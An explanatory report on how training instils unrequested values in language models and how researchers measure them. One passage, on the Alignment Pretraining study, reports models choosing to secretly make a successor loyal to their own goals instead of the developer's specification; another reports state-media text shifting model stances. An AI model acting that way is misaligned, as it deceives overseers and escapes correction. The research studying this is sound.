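# Implicit values in language model output: how training puts them there and how they differ from instructions

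## What implicit values are and how a model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from existing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them many things that facts alone cannot settle, and the replies favor one view or another. Sometimes the user asked for that view, but often nobody did, and it comes from how the developer trained the model. A value that shapes a reply through training, without anyone asking for it, is an implicit value.

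Suppose someone asks a language model only "Should my mother move into a care home?" One reply might begin with what the mother wants. It suggests asking her, lists ways to get help at home, says that families see this differently and that the choice is personal, and ends by saying that a move might suit her later. Another reply might begin with falls, missed medication and nights alone. It reminds the son or daughter that looking after a parent is a duty, and recommends visiting two or three homes this month and choosing one. Both replies could be free of false statements, and a person who saw only one would have little reason to suspect that the other was possible.

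The replies differ in emphasis, in what they present as contested, and in confidence. The first puts autonomy first, treats the question as one on which reasonable families disagree, and hedges with "might perhaps". The second puts safety and family duty first, doesn't present the question as contested, and makes a plain recommendation. These three features can vary separately. For example, a third reply could stress autonomy without hedging and insist that nobody should move a competent adult against her will. The hedged reply also makes a judgement. Calling the matter personal implies that no answer is better for people in general, and a doctor who had just treated the mother for a broken hip might dispute that.

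### Value, implicit value and stance

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, defines a value as any normative consideration that seems to shape a model's answer to a subjective question. A normative consideration concerns what ought to be, or what is better or worse. The paper's examples include factual accuracy as well as human wellbeing, so the term covers much more than morality. The hedging in the first care-home reply could therefore express a value such as epistemic humility.

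A response can show a value without naming it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who complains that their job does not match their role. A model might suggest reshaping the role, which points to personal agency as a value, or treating the mismatch as a chance to learn new skills, which points to professional growth. This approach draws on revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose.

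This definition is behavioural. Huang and colleagues judge values from patterns in responses and make no claim about intrinsic properties of the model. Saying that the first care-home reply expresses autonomy means only that a concern for autonomy would explain its content. It does not follow that the model cares about the mother, or that the same concern would guide its behaviour in another setting. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations alone can never fully determine the underlying values and that ambiguous cases require interpretation. The same reply could equally reflect respect for autonomy or training that discouraged firm advice on family matters. A single reply is also weak evidence because a model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so one model could produce both replies on different occasions.

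From here on, "implicit" describes a value that shapes an output because of training, without anyone having asked for it in the prompt. Huang and colleagues instead call a value explicit when the response states it outright and implicit when a reader has to infer it. A reply that declares "your mother's independence matters most" expresses an explicit value by their definition, but the value is still implicit as the word is used here if no prompt requested it.

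Only some requests leave room for such a lean. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt value-laden when it requires normative judgement rather than purely factual recall. This definition includes "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" but not "What is the current immigration rate?" By the same test, the care-home question is value-laden, while a question about the monthly fee is factual. Many requests fall in between. Answering "Are care homes safe?", for example, requires both statistics and a view on how much risk is acceptable.

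A stance is the position that a response takes on an issue: support, neutral or oppose. It is a position on the topic, not on the wording of the question, so a model that answers "yes, stop all immigration" opposes immigration. Bhatia and colleagues write *p*(*s* | *x*, *y*, *T*) for the probability that a response *y* to a prompt *x* takes stance *s* on a topic *T*. They average this probability over prompts on the topic and the model's responses to them to get three numbers, one per stance. They call these numbers the model's value on that topic, which is a narrower use of "value" than the one in this report because a stance contains less information. A reply that recommends the care home because the mother is lonely has the same stance as one that recommends it because she keeps falling, although the values behind them are quite different.

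### The training pipeline

A model's output depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers (405 billion of them in the largest Llama 3.1 model) that turn an input into probabilities for the next token. Developers train a model by changing these numbers in several stages. Most stages alter the same set of parameters, which is one reason a finished model has no record of which stage produced which tendency.

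The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The program predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A value can enter at this stage because it appears often in the text. If the forum threads, newspaper columns and charity leaflets mostly treat a parent's independence as the first thing to settle, a continuation that does the same becomes more probable, even though none of the people who wrote those pages was instructing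 a model. The developer's rules for keeping or discarding pages can have the same kind of effect, even if they concern only the quality of the prose.

Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies prompts and the responses the model should imitate. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but normally only the response tokens count, so it learns to write answers rather than questions. It also learns features of the examples that they were not meant to teach. Someone who writes an example answer about an elderly parent to demonstrate clear structure must still begin with something, such as the parent's wishes or the risks she faces, and the model learns from that opening as much as from the structure. Very often no person writes these answers. Lambert describes the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented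 model, which used about a million mostly synthetic examples drawn from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tülu 3 therefore also imitates those models' habits.

The next step is collecting preference data. For each prompt, a judge, who may be a person or another language model, compares two responses and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. This step changes no parameters, but it can easily introduce a value unnoticed, because the mark applies to the whole response and need not record the judge's reason. Lambert illustrates differences of style with two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt one tells the person to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick run-through and then gives the person permission to rest, saying that calm will matter more tomorrow than cramming. A judge might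 choose the second purely for its warmth, but the choice would also count in favour of its advice, which ranks calm above preparation.

A developer can then use these pairs to fit a reward model. This second model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, and the developer trains it until it tends to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. It gives each response a single score that combines clarity, accuracy, tone and any normative lean. It must also score responses to prompts that no judge saw, which it does by extrapolating from the pairs. If judges preferred gentle, noncommittal replies about bereavement, for example, the reward model may also give such replies a high score when the subject is a care home.

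Preference optimisation uses the judgements to adjust the main model. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the main model directly on the pairs. Lambert notes that fine-tuning, an earlier stage, works token by token towards one particular answer, while preference methods compare entire responses and also push the model away from the rejected kind. A way of answering can therefore become rare without anyone writing a rule against it. Lambert also warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and that training can over-optimise it. A slight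 bias in the scores could therefore become a consistent pattern in the model's responses.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model works on problems in mathematics, programming and similar fields, and its reward depends on a check of the result, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. Values can still enter in two ways, though this stage seems to leave the least room for them because no one's taste decides the score. First, developers choose which tasks to include, and so which abilities get the extra training. Second, the check typically rewards a definite answer and gives nothing for a thoughtful refusal to commit. This could in principle teach the model a firmness that carries over to questions without a correct answer, but whether it does is an empirical question.

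This order is a simplification. It fits InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Later recipes loop back to earlier stages. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems, filtered the model's outputs into a new fine-tuning set of roughly 800,000 samples, and then ran a final round of reinforcement learning with both checkable rewards and preference-based reward models. By 2026 several developers were training a separate specialist model for each domain and then teaching a single final model to match them. Nvidia used more than ten such specialists for its Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each loop is another chance for a habit from an earlier stage to enter the data for a later one. Lambert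 notes that the developers of the most complex models have not published their full recipes, so outsiders often cannot tell how many loops there were.

### Four origins of a value in an output

When a reply to the care-home question favours autonomy, the preference may have come from the user. A user who writes "She has always wanted to stay in her own house, help me make that work" is explicitly asking for a reply that favours autonomy.

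The lean may have come from the system prompt, the instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation and that users normally do not see. Lambert gives the playful example of a prompt to answer in the style of a pirate, but an operator can as easily write that the assistant serves a home-care agency and should promote independent living. To the user, the resulting lean would look like the model's own. It is not an implicit value, because somebody requested it in words, and deleting those words would remove the request.

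A third possible origin is the developer's specification, a written account of how its models should behave, which some developers call a constitution. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude itself uses its constitution to produce training data: conversations to which the constitution is relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. The responses can be used for fine-tuning and the rankings as preference data. Anthropic has also trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, both of which resemble ordinary pretraining text rather than demonstrations of how to answer. A value learned in any of these ways counts as implicit because no prompt contains it, even though the developer intended it.

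The remaining source of implicit values is patterns in the data that nobody chose, such as the general leaning of web text about ageing parents, the openings that example writers happened to favour, or a correlation between warmth and caution in the responses that judges preferred. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the specification itself, states that in shaping Claude's personality "even inaction is a kind of action". Likewise, a developer that writes nothing about care homes will still release a model with some tendency on the subject.

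The specification and the unchosen regularities are hard to separate, partly because a specification has gaps that the data fill. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect the user's right to make decisions within their own life and to attend to their long-term wellbeing. In the care-home case, the user is the son or daughter, but the life in question is the mother's. She is a third party whose interests should also carry weight, and those instructions do not settle how far her independence should yield to her safety. Training on a stated principle can also produce a disposition that nobody stated. Askell and colleagues warn that a model taught always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even where this does not serve the person, may generalise from that narrow rule and put protecting itself before the needs of the person it is talking to. In a reply about an ageing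 mother, that disposition might show up as a polite referral to a social worker, which a reader could easily mistake for respect for the family's autonomy.

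## How values are measured in model output

A single reply about a care home can fit several values equally well, so researchers studying what a model favours collect many outputs and interpret them by a fixed rule. Most give the model a questionnaire written for people, make it choose between options, classify the position taken in its free text, or extract values from its conversations with real users. Each method leaves something out, and the same model can appear to hold quite different values depending on the method.

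### Questionnaires written for people

Psychologists and sociologists already have standard questionnaires for human values, so it takes little work to give one to a model and compare its answers with people's. For example, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) has 40 items covering ten broad values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, benevolence and self-direction. Each item describes a person, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents rate how much they are like that person from 1 to 6.

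A model's answer depends on the layout of the question as well as its content. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 survey questions. They varied the order of the answer options and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option, neither of which changes the question's meaning. The average shift in answers often exceeded 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. A researcher who tried only one layout could easily mistake its effect for a cultural leaning.

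Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this noise more closely. They gave twelve models the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular-rational values. For each model and question, they calculated the standard deviation of the answers over ten random seeds and over thirty wordings of the system prompt, then divided the sum of the two by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question (42%), meaning that the noise exceeded the differences the survey is meant to detect. Changing only the tone of the system prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, a distance comparable to that between actual countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

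The ratio shows whether the survey can distinguish between models. If every model gave nearly the same answer, the spread between them would be tiny and the ratio high, even though the shared answer might be real. This helps explain how Nguyen and Ahmad found such noisy coordinates yet still replicated the older finding of a Western lean. Every model they could place on the map fell in its self-expression half.

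Questionnaires also have no way to score a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B refused, whatever the prompt, to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable. These refusals are informative about its training, but the map treats them as missing data. The system prompts in this survey also cast the model as a human being, so its answers may reflect the model's representation of a typical person, which could differ from the values expressed in its ordinary replies.

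### Forced choices and the Bradley-Terry formula

Many researchers describe a dilemma and make the model pick one of two actions, because values matter most when they conflict. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) used DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday conflicts. In one, a woman must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. The dataset links disclosure to values such as honesty and courage, and silence to privacy and independence. The model receives only the dilemma and the two actions, so its choice is a sort of revealed preference.

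Turning a long list of choices into a value ranking takes a rule, and a common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each value *i* a score s_i, and the probability that *i* wins against another value *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Suppose autonomy has a score of 1.5 and safety a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model should pick the option that favours autonomy in about 73% of conflicts between the two, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. In practice, researchers start with the number of times each value wins and find the scores that make those counts most probable. If autonomy wins 73 conflicts out of 100, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

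The scores are relative, so adding 10 to each would not change the formula's predictions. A value ranked last may still shape many replies where no other value conflicts with it. The formula also assumes that the values have a single order. Suppose a model favours autonomy over safety, safety over fairness, and fairness over autonomy, each in 73% of conflicts, and each pair conflicts equally often. The best fit gives all three values the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which hides the model's three clear preferences.

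Real options rarely represent only one value, so Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. It treats the values behind an option as a team whose strength is the sum of its members' scores. Every value starts at 25. In their worked example, the model first picks an option with five values over one with two, and the winning values' scores rise only to 25.013 because the algorithm already gives five values a high chance of beating two. The model then picks an option with three values over one with four, and the score for honesty jumps to 29.465. The ranking therefore depends on both the model's choices and the number of value labels on each option.

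Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference when it has none. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. When Khan and colleagues re-examined this work and let the model also answer that it was indifferent, the high-level findings did not replicate.

### Stance in free text

A third method uses prose, the format people usually ask a model for. The researcher lets the model write, and a classifier, now usually another language model, labels the stance of each text. Bhatia and colleagues use such labels to track a model's stances through training.

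A stance label doesn't record a text's emphasis or confidence. The neutral category is a particular problem because it can group very different replies. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used "neither" for refusals, for arguments on both sides and for everything else short of clear agreement or disagreement. A reply that calls the care-home decision personal would get the same label as a flat refusal to discuss it, although only the first treats the matter as contested.

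### Values extracted from real conversations

The fourth method analyzes real conversations. Huang and colleagues took a random sample of 700,000 conversations on Claude.ai from 18 to 25 February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed conversations that relied mainly on facts, which left 308,210, or 44%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and named each value in the assistant's replies in one to four words. The researchers told it to look for values that the assistant promoted through its choices and framing, "especially where it has discretion", and for cases where the assistant redirected a request. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations.

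Huang and colleagues' method records values in model output regardless of where they came from, as two examples from public chatbot logs show. In the first, a user asks for proof that currency trading violates Islamic law. The assistant replies that scholars disagree and recommends consulting one, and it does so again when the user insists. The extracted values are epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. The user had asked for none of these, so they appear to be implicit values in the sense used here. In the second, a user asks for shorter titles for products such as plastic chilli strings and fake puddings, and the assistant shortens them. The extracted values are helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, but the user had explicitly requested concise titles. The method's totals therefore combine requested and unrequested values.

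Those totals contain 3,307 distinct values, and conversations averaged four mentions each. The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the subjective conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Huang and colleagues grouped the values into five families. Practical values made up 31.4% of mentions, epistemic ones 22.2%, social ones 21.4%, protective ones 13.9% and personal ones 11.1%.

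The rarer values depend heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually frequent in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. Claude's replies strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of conversations, typically when the user wanted harmful or explicit content. When Claude resisted, it was also more likely to state ethical values such as harm prevention, which mostly stayed implicit in supportive exchanges.

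Claude's replies presumably help the user in far more than 23.4% of conversations, so that figure partly depends on the extracting model's threshold for listing helpfulness. Huang and colleagues considered removing such baseline values but kept them because they make up so much of what the assistant expresses. They also had trouble with text written at a user's request. If a user asks for a prayer, the extractor may list religious devotion, which guides the text but hardly reflects a leaning of the model.

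The sample covers one company's models during one week. The method needs large amounts of usage data, so nobody can apply it to a model before release. It also doesn't control for what users ask. If one model shows more "patient autonomy" than another, its users may have asked more medical questions.

### Whether the methods agree

If the four methods measured one stable property, a model's results under one would predict its results under another. Röttger and colleagues tested this early on with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 political propositions that offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. They found twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which had used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, the most compliant of their ten models gave valid answers to about three quarters of the propositions, and four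 gave none. Of 100 invalid answers they examined, 63 argued both sides and 6 were refusals.

They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about the same propositions, for instance in a blog post, while still requiring a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in prose on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. This suggests that the gap comes partly from a tendency to agree with statements in one format or to argue against them in the other, and only partly from political content. Wording also affected the results within each format. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the propositions, shifted its position on the test's map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

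Both models date from 2023. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test's fixed format as a consistent and tractable basis for large comparisons, citing Rozado's finding that models' political leanings point in the same direction across different questionnaires. It limits its own conclusions to positions on this test. The two views are compatible, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map under all ten paraphrases of the multiple-choice prompt, and only their exact positions were unreliable.

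Measured values also depend on the length of the answer. Nair and Wang compared the forced choices described above with long answers of 5, 10 or 20 arguments, in which they told the model to put its most preferred values first. They studied five families of small models, each before and after post-training. Value preferences in the short answers correlated only weakly with those in the long ones. Answers of 10 and 20 arguments agreed more closely with each other than with answers of 5. Post-training made the short and long results somewhat more consistent, but it did not reliably improve consistency between different lengths on broad social questions such as crime and automation.

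Some of that disagreement may come from the scoring. For the long answers, Nair and Wang recorded how early each value first appeared and averaged this over only the answers that contained it. A value that came first in a single answer would therefore outrank one that came second in every answer. The forced-choice scores do not work this way, so the two rankings could differ even for a perfectly consistent model. None of the models had more than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

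In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ten much more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model completed the PVQ-40, then gave advice on 36 types of conflict, each in five versions. In one, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse, which sets achievement against benevolence. The model said in free text what the person should do and why, and GPT-4o scored the answer from 1 to 6 on each of the two values. Zhang and colleagues centred the scores to compare each value's standing relative to the other nine.

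All ten models scored higher on benevolence and tradition in the conflicts than on the questionnaire, by an average of 0.64 and 0.78 points. Nine scored lower on conformity, with an average drop of 0.99 points across all ten, and eight scored lower on universalism, which covers concern for all people and for nature. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities.

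The wording of the prompts could explain at least part of the difference between the model's questionnaire answers and its advice. The questionnaire prompt told the model to compare each portrait with the behavioural guidelines it was trained to follow, while the conflict prompt asked what somebody else should do. A model trained to be polite and follow rules would match the conformity portraits closely, but it could still advise a person to defy convention without contradicting itself.

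In another condition, the model had to make an immediate binary choice in an emergency, with no compromise allowed. Compared with the ordinary conflicts, security rose in all ten models, and tradition, which had risen before, fell in nine. Because the emergency and the forced choice were introduced together, we can't tell which mattered. Instructions also readily changed the models' value profiles. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat a given value as their supreme principle, that value ranked first in all twenty tests, even when it was power, which normally ranked ninth or tenth. A survey prompt that assigns the model an identity is therefore unlikely to be neutral.

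### Models that judge models

Most of these results depend on using one language model to label another's output, because nobody can label hundreds of thousands of texts by hand. Researchers usually justify this by comparing a small sample of the model's labels with human judgement.

| Study | What the judging model did | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Listed values in Claude's replies | Reviewers checked the lists for 80 conversations | 98.8% matched human judgement |
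| Zhang and colleagues | Scored how strongly advice expressed a value | Three students scored 150 responses | Correlation of 0.75 with the students, who reached 0.76 among themselves |
| Röttger and colleagues | Labelled agreement or disagreement | Two authors labelled 200 responses | 99% to 100% accurate |
| Nair and Wang | Split answers into arguments and assigned values | Inspection of samples | Generally accurate |

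The figures measure different things. Stance is the easiest to measure, but 79% of the 200 responses that Röttger and colleagues checked expressed disagreement and only ten fell under "neither", so the test provides little evidence about ambiguous cases. Huang and colleagues' 98.8% comes from reviewers who saw the extracted list and judged whether it covered what they would have named. People are more likely to accept a plausible list than to produce the same one themselves, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether their six reviewers agreed with each other.

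A correlation can miss a bias that affects rankings. Zhang and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each value and averaged the results. If GPT-4o scored benevolence one point too high in every response, its correlation with the students would not change, but benevolence would move up the ranking. GPT-4o also wrote the dilemmas that it later scored. A second judge, Qwen3.6-plus, agreed with GPT-4o slightly more closely (0.80) than the students agreed with each other. That could mean that models score more consistently than people, or that the two models read the responses in a similar way that the students don't share.

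Bias shared by a model and its judge is hardest to detect when everyone involved regards the view as neutral. Huang and colleagues used Claude to judge Claude, and they note that it may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its training emphasised it, although familiarity could also make its readings more accurate. A judge seems just as likely to miss a value. If it learned from similar data that care decisions are a personal matter, it may not recognise "this is your family's choice" as a value. A second model with similar training, or reviewers from the same background, could also overlook it. Judges from different developers would help, as would annotators who disagree about the topic and record their own labels before seeing the model's.

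### What each method can support

Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to a particular setting and testing every result against changes in wording. The evidence since then mostly supports them. A questionnaire can support a claim about a broad direction that survives many wordings, such as the lean towards self-expression, but placing a model at an exact position on a map requires showing that the noise is smaller than the differences. Forced choices suit comparisons between models because every model faces the same conflict, but the resulting order is established only for those dilemmas and that format. Stance labels can show which side a model's prose takes and whether this changes during training, but not which value is behind the position. Of the four methods, only extraction from conversations shows how often values appear in real use, though for one product and one period.

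None of these methods shows by itself that a value is implicit. To show that, a researcher has to keep requests for the value out of both the system prompt and the user's message, and check that it still appears. Tracing the value to a particular stage of training also requires comparing versions of a model that differ only in that stage.

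## What pretraining text contributes

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, without any explicit instruction about what to value. For each token, the training procedure computes a loss, −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and about 2.3 if p was 0.1. The average loss over a corpus is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context. Suppose that web pages continue "Mum couldn't manage alone any more, so we" with "found a carer" 70% of the time and "found a care home" 30% of the time. A model that predicts well will assign roughly these probabilities, and so will favour "found a carer".

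Single words carry evaluations in the same way. Americans call the same tax on inheritances the "estate tax" or the "death tax". Pages that use "death tax" mostly go on to attack the tax, so the name alone makes a model more likely to continue with an attack. The text also shows which questions are open. Newspapers print arguments for and against a higher retirement age, and writers on each side usually mention the other. Hardly anyone now argues about whether children should work in mines. Writers take the answer for granted, so a model that predicts their sentences will also write as if the answer were settled.

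### Frequency and association

The share of the text that holds a view is only part of what a model learns. It also learns which views go with which kinds of speaker or document. If d stands for a kind of document, the overall frequency of a view is

P(view) = Σ P(d) × P(view | d)

Suppose 80% of the pages about care homes are newspaper columns and forum threads, and 70% of those put independence first. The other 20% are clinical pages, and only 20% of those put independence first. Overall, 60% of the pages do (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). But a base model should favour independence about 20% of the time when its prompt is the opening of a geriatrician's letter, and about 70% of the time when it is a forum post. The prompt contains clues about the type of document, so the association between document type and values matters at least as much as the overall frequency.

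A question typed into a chatbot looks like neither kind of page. A base model's predictions for an "AI assistant" depend partly on descriptions of such assistants in the corpus, which a researcher who only counts opinions will miss.

### The political lean of open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) counted left- and right-leaning documents in samples of the training data for OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three openly documented models whose training corpora do not overlap. They drew uniform random samples of about 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the others, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models together labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covered everything without an evident lean, including recipes.

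| Corpus | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
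| SFT mix | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Political text is a small part of every corpus, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all of them. The true skew may be larger, because the classifier missed more left-leaning text. On news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, often calling the rest neutral. Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the documents came from, and again found more from left-leaning outlets. That check was not fully independent, because it counted only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right. It also relied on a list in which 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning.

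The last column of the table compares the text with the models. A second classifier recorded whether each document supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules. Ceron and colleagues then scored each corpus on each policy as (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. To measure the models' positions, they used 72 versions of each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, including one on free childcare for at least three days a week, and sampled 30 answers to each version. The correlation between corpus and model across the eight policies averaged 0.88. It was already above 0.9 for OLMo 3's base model, and later training stages raised it only a little.

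So the direction of OLMo 3's political stances was there before any post-training, and fine-tuning alone can't have created it. The base models' signal was weak, though. OLMo 3's base model and Falcon2 had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policies, and Pythia had none on four.

Ceron and colleagues say that this doesn't show that the text caused the stances, and their data give a good reason for caution. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon2's stances would probably match OLMo 3's corpus about as well as they match Falcon2's own. We therefore can't tell from the correlation which text produced the stances, or whether something else the models have in common did. Each figure is also based on only eight points. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model with the same pattern of opinions as its corpus, but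 held half as strongly, would still score 1. Establishing cause requires changing the text and measuring how the model's stances respond.

### Changing the text

In June 2026, *The Economist* tested 25 models on questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. One of the models, Talkie, was trained on texts published before 1931. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that every model except Talkie landed in the self-expression half of the cultural map, which Nguyen and Ahmad also used. Talkie's answers were more conservative and less secular. Two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, were further towards self-expression than Sweden.

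The half of the map a model falls in is a broad enough result that some noise from wording should not change it. Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă* presents Talkie as a demonstration that changing the training texts can significantly change the answers. That is probably right, but Talkie is a single model, and the test did not hold its size, developer or later training constant. Talkie also came out less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa are today, which is odd if it simply reflects the past. One possible reason is that people published before 1931 were a small, fairly urban group even in their own countries, so their books poorly represent what their neighbours believed.

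In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines and similar beings as evil. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% of machine-written documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

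The test put each base model in the position of an AI assistant and offered it two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the assistant's own goals. Tice and colleagues call the second kind of choice misaligned. They had written documents to match some of the questions, on average about 2,800 per question for each kind of choice, but none for the rest, which came from textbooks.

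| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions that none of the documents covered. Adding bad examples changed the result by six points on questions the documents covered and not at all on the others. Tice and colleagues presented the options in both orders, so a model with no preference would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary web text did only slightly better than this, and the one with extra bad examples scored about 50%, so neither consistently favoured misbehaviour.

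This experiment is more about association than frequency. One per cent of the text can't much alter the overall balance of opinion about honesty or power, but it can greatly change how AIs are depicted in the corpus. The same could presumably happen with other values, such as an assistant's supposed views on family duty, though Tice and colleagues tested only behaviour relevant to AI safety. Their questions were multiple choice, and the models had been trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice material to prepare them for the format, so the effect may be larger or smaller in free prose.

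In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues continued the pretraining of an existing model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, the altered model's answer to a Chinese question about China's leaders, institutions or politics was more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, compared with about 50% if the training had no effect. The change also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, which share tokens with Chinese.

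Here the text clearly caused the shift. But the documents came all together at the very end, which is about the most effective way to present them. The same 6,400 documents might have had much less effect if they had been scattered through hundreds of billions of tokens.

### The language of the prompt

Language is one of the strongest clues to what kind of document comes next. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for five-word sequences shared with Chinese state-coordinated media and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents. These were 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese documents, but the share reached 24% among those that mention political leaders or institutions. A question in Chinese about a Chinese leader therefore falls within the subject area where this material is most concentrated. Commercial models were evidently trained on such material too, since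 they completed distinctive state-media phrases 3% to 10% of the time when given the first half, at least as often as ordinary web phrases.

Nine annotators compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries that each have one dominant language, models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government than their English answers where the press was less free. Where the press was very free, the answers in the two languages hardly differed.

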